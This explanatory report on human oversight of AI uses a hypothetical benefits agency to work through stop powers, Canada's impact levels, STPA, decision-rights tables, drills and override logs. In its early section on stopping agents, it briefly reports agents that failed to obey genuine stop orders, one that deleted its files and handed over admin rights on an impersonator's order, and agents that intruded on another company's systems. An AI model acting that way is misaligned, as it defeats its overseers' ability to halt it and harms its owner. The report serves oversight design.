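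This arrangement also lets her stop the agent in the middle of a task. Once she withdraws permission, the software refuses the agent's next request. If the software checked permission only when the task began, the agent could carry on with the access it already had. She doesn't need to understand the model's reasoning or approve each of 40 steps.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found that few documented deployments reliably achieve all of this. Two major gaps they identify are enforcement while an agent is running and limits on the combined effect of separately permitted actions. For example, an agent with permission to suspend a payment might suspend 2,000 in a minute. The agency could cap suspensions at 20 an hour and require a manager's approval beyond that, which would also keep the requests few enough for the manager to read.

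Withdrawing an agent's permission does not recall a letter it has already sent. Perez therefore proposes a delay between an instruction and any irreversible effect, for example by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. The agency's ten working days before a suspension already provide such a delay. If the agency used agents to make decisions faster and shortened that delay accordingly, it would lose much of the benefit of being able to stop them.

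The system also needs a way to verify who is giving the order. In one case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. An agent may also fail to obey a genuine order to stop, although Perez found this in only two of the 1,213 incidents. For both reasons, the means of checking an order and carrying it out should be outside the agent's control.

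### One agent, several stops

If the benefits agency's AI agents begin suspending the wrong people's benefits, the caseworker, the agency and the companies that provide the agents can each stop something different.

| Who | What they can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| User: a caseworker | The task she gave her agent | Her colleagues' agents |
| Deployer: the agency | All its agents, by cancelling their access to records, email and payments | Suspensions already scheduled in the payment system, and the same model at other organisations |
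| Provider of the model | New output, for one customer or for all | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| Cloud company | The server that runs the agents' software | The model, and any copy of the software on another server |

The agency is best placed to handle this emergency, because it can halt all its own agents without disturbing anyone else's. It would also have to cancel the scheduled suspensions, or claimants would lose their payments even after every agent had stopped. If the fault lay in the model and affected other organisations too, only the provider could stop it everywhere. But the provider cannot see the agency's files, so it might learn of the fault only from the agency's report.

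The law can make this division worse. Under the AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties. The company that trained the model may still be the only one able to switch it off. That company must give the new provider information and technical access, but only to help it comply with the Act, not to stop the system. Perez found no law that requires the companies behind a single agent to cooperate in stopping it, and proposes that they agree on a binding plan before deployment.

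The victim of an agent may have to act without any of them. In July 2026 Hugging Face detected and shut out the OpenAI agents before it knew where they came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace them to itself. Hugging Face could protect its own computers, but it could not halt the agents or find out whom to ask.

Researchers have proposed computer chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their authorisation. The agency could do the same with its agents, without special chips, by giving them access that expires every hour unless a manager renews it. If nobody renewed it, the agents would stop, so a fault that began on Friday night could not continue until Monday. But a manager who forgot to renew the access would halt useful work, and a busy one might renew it every hour without checking. The agents would also need to finish or undo any task in progress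 before their access expired, so that no claimant had a payment suspended without being sent a letter.

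## How can a norm be turned into an authority rule?

Access that expires every hour protects the benefits agency only if someone has decided who may renew it and when they should refuse. Advice to organisations often recommends such rules without explaining how to write them. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points*, for example, recommends "clear escalation paths and override procedures" for systems involved in critical decisions. An agency that accepted this advice would still have to decide who may override which decisions.

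Several methods can help turn a norm into an authority rule. Each starts from different material, such as a value, a risk score or a map of who controls what, so each supplies some parts of the rule but not others.

### From values to design requirements

In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), Ibo van de Poel described a hierarchy with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. In one of his examples, housing for laying hens, the value of animal welfare leads to a norm that hens have enough living space, and then to a minimum floor area for each bird. Designers move down the hierarchy by making each value or norm more specific, much as Richardson proposed for ethical norms. They can also move back up by asking what each requirement is for.

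At the benefits agency, one designer could turn fairness into the norm that nobody should lose income through a mistake that staff could have caught. The designer could then require that the software not suspend any payment until a caseworker has confirmed the overpayment. Another designer could read fairness as identical treatment and require the software to apply one cut-off to everybody. The hierarchy helps the two designers see that they disagree about the norm rather than the software, but it does not settle which of them is right.

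Van de Poel supported the hierarchy with argument and examples, but did not test whether designers who used it built different systems. In early pilot training sessions, Prégent and Grinbaum found that participants who had spotted an ethical problem struggled even to connect it with a relevant general requirement. They also cite a survey in which practitioners found it particularly hard to turn requirements into design measures.

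### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* ties the required human involvement to a system's likely impact. It has applied since 2019 to software that makes or supports administrative decisions. The government last amended it on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

A department finds its level by answering a questionnaire, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce risk, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the second set of points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four levels:

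| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Under the current directive, human involvement still increases with the impact level. In the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the main division was between Levels II and III. Software could decide without direct human involvement up to Level II, but from Level III the process needed specific points for human intervention, and a human had to make the final decision. A later consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that people be able to override the system's decisions at the lower levels too. It also proposed that departments record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and use these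 records to correct problems.

Under a rule that a human must make the final decision, the benefits agency's software could not suspend the 500 payments whose files nobody had opened, so those payments would continue by default. Whether the rule applies depends on the system's risk score. Suppose the system has 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III, where the rule applies. If the agency also earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II. Under the 2023 text, the agency could then let the software suspend payments without a human decision.

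Those points can reflect real safeguards, such as audit trails and a way to challenge decisions, so the deduction has a rationale. But an audit trail does not prevent someone from losing the money they need for rent. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for a question about safeguards, but for a question about risk, not knowing the answer can lower the level.

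The directive's scope is more protective. It covers scores, triage and intermediate decisions even when an officer makes the final one, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A Canadian department therefore cannot avoid the directive by arguing, as SCHUFA did, that someone else makes the decision. But some institutions are exempt, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and also pays child benefits.

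*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that Canada's employment and transport agencies, its veterans' department and its federal police have all assessed systems with the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that handles Employment Insurance work gave the tool 30 points and placed it in Level I. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recounts that an immigration lawyer uses the published assessments to understand decisions about clients. These examples show that the process produces information outsiders can use, but not that it led a department to give anyone the power to override a decision or that fewer people received wrong decisions.

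### A template with two layers

Gaube and colleagues start by describing the people and technology involved. Their framework has a task layer, where people and an AI system do the work, and an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. One person can belong to both. For example, a caseworker who uses the model's flags to choose files is part of the task layer, but she is also part of the oversight layer when she clears a wrong flag.

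To fill in the template, an organisation describes the task, the AI system, the people and the organisational rules. It then describes who oversees them, with what tools and under what constraints. Finally, it sets out how overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene, separately for each kind of oversight it uses. To monitor well, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act, and the action must be feasible at that moment. The benefits agency's answers would show that its caseworkers are able to clear flags, but clearing all the wrong ones within ten days is not feasible.

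The paper applies the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, software transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. The hiring manager may ignore the score and judge an applicant independently. Technicians and compliance officers can stop the scoring module altogether.

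Filling in the template revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other, but the completed form still has gaps. Overseers are to decide according to their training, their duties and "their own discretion", so the form does not specify how poor the audio must be before the manager ignores a score. It also gives two groups the power to stop the module without specifying who may restart it or what happens if the two groups disagree.

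Gaube and colleagues left the examples uneven to show that organisations can adapt the template, and an employer could add the missing rules. Because the paper's co-authors filled in the forms themselves, the examples are evidence that the template can reveal problems on paper, but not that it changes what employers or hospitals do.

### Hazards and decision rights

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses an organisation wants to prevent. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it partly because accidents can happen when every component works as intended. Analysts list the losses, draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives, and then ask how each control action could lead to a loss. STPA distinguishes four ways, which apply to clearing a flag as follows:

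- Nobody clears a wrong flag, because nobody opened the file.
- A caseworker clears a correct flag.
- A caseworker clears a wrong flag too late, after the suspension.
- The clearance ends too soon, so the same flag returns next month.

The analysts then look for the causes of each failure and write constraints to prevent it. For the first, they could require that the software never suspend a payment before someone has read the file. This makes STPA particularly good at exposing bad defaults, which pledges and laws often don't address. But the result depends on which losses they listed at the start. If the agency counted only overpayments as losses, the analysts would count 500 suspensions without review as a success.

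Engineers use STPA in aviation, car making and other industries, and its developers report that it has found hazards older methods missed. That is a good reason to try it elsewhere, but finding a hazard in a benefits process would not ensure that managers removed it.

A table of decision rights is simpler. In the common RACI version, managers mark for each task who is responsible for doing it, who is accountable, whom to consult and whom to inform. The agency could make its caseworkers responsible for reviewing flags and its director accountable for suspensions without giving anyone the power to clear a flag. RAPID, a version from the consultancy Bain, avoids this gap by recording who recommends, who must agree, who gives input, who decides and who carries out the decision. The agency could record that the model recommends a suspension, a caseworker decides and the payment software carries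 it out.

Bain consultants Paul Rogers and Marcia Blenko promoted RAPID in 2006 with examples of companies that had benefited from clearer roles. Consultants tend to choose successful examples, so these are weak evidence of how often such tables help. The table also has no place for grounds or deadlines, so the caseworker could be correctly named in it and still not know on day nine whether a bank statement is enough.

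| Method | What it takes in | What it produces | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values hierarchy | A value such as fairness | Design requirements with reasons | Which valid specification to adopt |
| Canada's directive | Answers to 106 questions | An impact level and the human involvement it requires | Which human acts, and on what grounds |
| Gaube and colleagues' template | A description of the task, system, people and organisation | A plan for monitoring and intervening | Thresholds, conflicts and restart |
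| STPA | Losses to prevent and a map of who controls what | Constraints on unsafe actions and omissions | Which losses count, and how much |
| Table of decision rights | A list of decisions and people | A role for each person in each decision | Grounds, deadlines and defaults |

International standards may eventually make some of these answers more uniform. In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers how control passes between a system and a person. The two bodies have also been drafting guidance on human oversight, numbered 42105. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a standard for logging, transparency and human oversight to support the AI Act. That standard was not yet available in October 2026.

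A standard that has to cover both surgical robots and benefits decisions could require an agency to name who can stop or override the system and to test the stop button, but it could hardly specify whether a caseworker or an appeals officer should have that authority.

### From the pledge to a rule

The agency can combine the methods by using the values hierarchy to choose a purpose, STPA to examine the process, and a table of decision rights to assign powers. It would have to supply whatever these methods don't cover. The following procedure assumes the agency is in the UK, where the rules on automated decisions apply.

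The head of the agency first chooses the main purpose of oversight. Crootof and colleagues warn against adding a human to an algorithm and assuming that the pair will combine the strengths of both. Naming one purpose makes that assumption easier to check. Here the purpose is to prevent households from losing income because of wrong flags, though the pledge would equally allow the agency to focus on recovering public money or giving every claimant a hearing. The head can defend the choice by pointing out that the agency can usually recover an overpayment later but cannot undo an eviction.

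Staff then map the process: wage records arrive, the model flags 2,000 payments, letters go out, caseworkers review files, the software suspends payments, rent falls due and some claimants appeal. They write down who can still change the outcome at each step. The map shows that nobody checks the flags before the letters go out, although one faulty wage record could frighten hundreds of people.

The next task is to find the last step that can be reversed. A caseworker can prevent any loss of income until the suspension takes effect, so someone must be able to override a single case before then. The agency can't recall a posted letter, so the best time to halt a faulty batch is before it is posted. The harm may have begun by the time of an appeal, which is a reason to make appeals quick.

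The caseworker who reads the file is best placed to override a single flag because she is the most likely to see a fact that the model lacks. She needs a button that cancels the suspension, written permission to use it, and an assurance that a reasonable mistake will not count against her. She also needs time, and the Dutch data protection authority's 2025 guidance calls for manageable workloads as well as genuine authority to override, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. An appeals officer who took no part in the decision can reverse a suspension, and the manager or a deputy can halt the batch.

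A caseworker should clear a flag when a fact that a colleague could check raises the chance of error above one in six. The agency uses this threshold because it considers a wrongful suspension five times as bad as a missed overpayment. A bank statement showing an early wage is enough. The list of accepted evidence ends with "any other checkable fact" so that it covers unforeseen cases such as tribunal back pay. Serious hardship is a separate ground, which lets a caseworker postpone a correct suspension for up to four weeks. The woman in hospital would keep her payment for that time but still owe the money.

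Under the default, payment continues until a caseworker confirms the overpayment. The agency replaces its ten-day deadline with a target of 14 working days, which gives the ten caseworkers time to open all 2,000 files. If they miss the target, the agency bears the cost of the delay instead of the claimant. If the fraud team disagrees with a clearance, it can refer the file to the appeals officer, but the clearance stands until the officer has heard both sides. During a halt, nobody may suspend a payment from that batch.

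The rule for halting a batch needs its own evidence, so the ten caseworkers read a random 150 of the 2,000 files on the last working day before the letters go out. If 47 or more of those flags are wrong, the manager must halt the batch. That is just over 31%, the error rate above which cancelling every flag does less harm than reviewing them, given the agency's costs and the skill it assumes its caseworkers have. If 40% of all the flags were wrong, the sample would fail to trigger a halt only about once in 100 months. If 20% were wrong, it would almost never trigger one.

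After a halt, the director may restart the batch once staff have corrected the cause and a new sample has passed. Because the director makes this decision, a manager who acts on a worrying sign does not also have to declare the system safe again. The director must review the halt every five working days, so that it cannot continue merely because nobody wants to end it.

### The finished rules

In the table, "pledge" marks an entry that follows from the agency's public promise, "law" one that rests on legal rules, "evidence" one that rests on research, and "choice" one that someone at the agency must defend.

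| Rule | Step | Actor | Basis | Effect and default | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override of one case | Before the suspension takes effect (law) | A caseworker who has read the file (evidence) | A checkable fact that raises the chance of error above one in six (choice); a legal exception (law); serious hardship, for a postponement (choice) | Flag cancelled and record corrected (choice); payment continues until a caseworker confirms the overpayment (choice) | Reasons recorded for every decision (pledge); monthly sample of cleared and confirmed flags (evidence) |
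| Reversal on appeal | After the suspension, when the claimant asks (law) | An appeals officer who took no part in the decision (choice) | The whole file and any new evidence (choice); the same one-in-six standard (choice) | Payment restored with arrears (law); payment resumes if the officer has not decided within ten working days (choice) | Reasons sent to the claimant (pledge); further appeal to a tribunal (law) |
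| Halt of the batch | Before the letters go out, or at any later point (choice) | The manager or a named deputy (choice) | A random sample of files (evidence); 47 wrong flags in 150 oblige the manager to act (choice); a smaller number permits it (choice) | Letters and suspensions stop while payments continue (choice); no letters go out until staff have checked the sample (choice); the director decides on restart (choice) | A named official explains each halt and each refusal to halt (pledge) |

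Fifteen of the 26 entries are choices, and only three follow from the pledge. Those three concern giving reasons and answering for decisions, which transparency and accountability require. Fairness and meaningful oversight influenced many of the other entries, but only after the agency head had decided what those two norms were for.

The entries marked "law" are legal requirements only because the agency has chosen to keep its suspensions from counting as solely automated. Under the UK GDPR's rules on *Automated individual decision-making* and the ICO's draft guidance, they count as solely automated unless a caseworker properly reviews them beforehand. The agency could instead accept that status and provide the legal safeguards.

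Once a caseworker properly confirms every suspension, claimants lose the safeguards for solely automated decisions, including the right to obtain human intervention, and must rely on the ordinary right to appeal under benefit law. The agency adopts the ICO's standard that a reviewer should consider the original data and any new evidence, but the table marks this as a choice because the law would no longer require it.

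The evidence is also weaker than the label may suggest. Research supports giving the override to someone with information the model lacks, and it shows that individual reviewers can fail to notice when a system gets worse, but it does not show that samples of 150 files are the best remedy.

### Planted errors

The agency should test these rules before relying on them. *Human review*, from the ICO's audit toolkit, recommends testing the review process on a sample of decisions. The agency could mix resolved files into the caseworkers' usual work to see how well they tell wrong flags from right ones. It could plant a different set of files to check whether the rule itself is clear.

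Suppose staff prepare 20 such files, each with a difficulty about authority. In one, a bank statement shows an early wage but there is no employer's letter. In another, the fraud team has restored a flag that a caseworker cleared. In a third, a correctly flagged claimant is in hospital. All ten caseworkers work through the same 20 files, which takes 100 hours in total.

If six caseworkers clear the flag on the basis of the bank statement and four refuse, the rule needs a clearer sentence about bank statements. If all ten refuse, the rule may be clear to them and still be wrong. If they agree on what to do but can't postpone a suspension in the software, the agency has found that they lack the means to apply the rule. An average accuracy score would not distinguish between these problems.

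Airports use a similar method, adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage to measure screeners' performance and keep them alert. The agency should tell its caseworkers that planted files exist, without identifying them, and ensure that no planted file can lead to a real letter or suspension. It should also keep the results out of the provider's retraining data. The ICO's toolkit warns that reviewers' mistakes can introduce errors into an AI system's later decisions, and planted mistakes could do the same.

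### A timed stop drill

To test the halt, the agency can run a drill on a copy of its system. At one o'clock on the day the letters are due, a caseworker tells the manager that 47 flags in the sample are wrong. Posting starts at two and takes an hour. If the manager needs 90 minutes to find the right person and stop the software, about 1,000 letters would already have been posted. The agency would then have to start posting later or involve fewer people in stopping the software.

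Those running the drill should record when someone first reported the problem, when the manager gave the order, and when all letters and suspensions had stopped. The manager may give the order within five minutes while a separate payment system continues to process suspensions that caseworkers confirmed earlier. Some drills should take place while the manager is on leave, because a deputy who has never used the power may not have a working login.

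Staff also need to practise the restart, because a drill that ends when the screen shows "stopped" would miss two possible faults. If the software begins the batch again from the first file, 1,000 people may receive a second letter. If it resumes from the middle without checking, it may send out the same wrong flags that led to the halt.

### A log of overrides and refusals

A log that records only overrides cannot show when someone should have used the power and did not. The agency should also record each time a caseworker confirms a flag despite a claimant's objection, an appeals officer refuses to restore a payment, or the manager decides against a halt. The Canadian draft requires departments to document overrides but does not mention refusals.

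The refusals can reveal a problem with the rule that a manager would miss by looking only at the overrides. Suppose caseworkers cleared 40 flags because of early wages last month and refused to clear another 25 because the claimants had no employer's letter. Both groups had the same kind of evidence, so some staff are still applying the old requirement. The manager can correct their instructions and reopen the 25 files.

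Such records can discourage staff from changing the computer's result, as happened in the Polish job centres, where staff had to give a reason for changing it but not for accepting it. The agency can ask for a one-sentence reason whether staff change the result or accept it. At two minutes each, reasons for all 2,000 files would take about 67 hours a month, or roughly nine days of one caseworker's time. The ICO's toolkit also recommends recording both what reviewers considered and what they did.

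Prégent and Grinbaum note that audit logs can improve accountability but also put privacy at risk. A caseworker's sentence about a claimant's illness could be more sensitive than the wage records. The agency should limit who can read the log and how long it keeps such details. It should also set the pass marks for all three tests in advance, because managers who have seen a poor result may decide it was good enough.

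### Objections to exact rules

Critics might expect exact rules to encourage box-ticking. A caseworker could attach any document to a file, record that she had found a checkable fact and clear the flag without thinking. Earlier critics of ethics checklists also worried that people would treat a completed form as proof that they had met a requirement. The risk exists even when intentions are good. An organisation could mechanically complete the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) published in May 2026.

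Vague rules can lead to box-ticking, since an agency can tick a box marked "human oversight" more easily than it can pass a drill in which staff must stop the system. People who do the work may also want more precision. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, reviewers asked for a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks. The agency can specify exactly who may act and when, and still leave room for judgement about unusual facts.

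Numerical triggers need particular care because a manager who sees 46 wrong flags in the sample might feel safe doing nothing if the trigger is 47. The finished rule therefore requires the manager to act at 47 but permits a halt at any lower number. It also requires an explanation of each refusal, so someone can ask about a month with 46.

Procedures can slow people down in an emergency, for example if the manager has to complete a form or convene a committee before halting a batch. The agency's rule avoids this delay by letting one person halt the batch immediately and record the reasons afterwards. Gaube and colleagues note that people can plan some interventions in advance and work out others at the time. Planning ahead saves time when a known problem occurs, just as the rule to follow TCAS means pilots don't have to argue with the controller.

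The objection is stronger when an emergency does not fit the rule. Suppose criminals break into the payment system at night and start redirecting benefits, and no one can reach the manager or the deputy. The agency could let the most senior person on duty pause any automated process until the next working day. That person might pause one for a bad reason and delay thousands of payments, so the head of the agency has to decide whether that risk is worse than having no one able to act in an emergency.

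The objection that exact rules hide value choices is harder to answer. "One in six" comes from a political judgement about how much worse one mistake is than the other, but it looks like a technical setting. Five years later, a caseworker may apply the number without knowing that someone chose it, and new managers may keep it because changing it seems to require statistical expertise. A vague pledge at least makes it obvious that people still have to decide what fairness means.

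The agency can reduce this danger by publishing the table with the labels, naming an official to defend each choice, and making the choices expire after two years unless that official renews them and gives reasons. Van de Poel's hierarchy helps because it lets a reader trace "one in six" back to the judgement behind it. Most claimants will never read the table, but the Canadian immigration lawyer found a use for published assessments, and a welfare lawyer could use the agency's table to argue that five to one is the wrong ratio.
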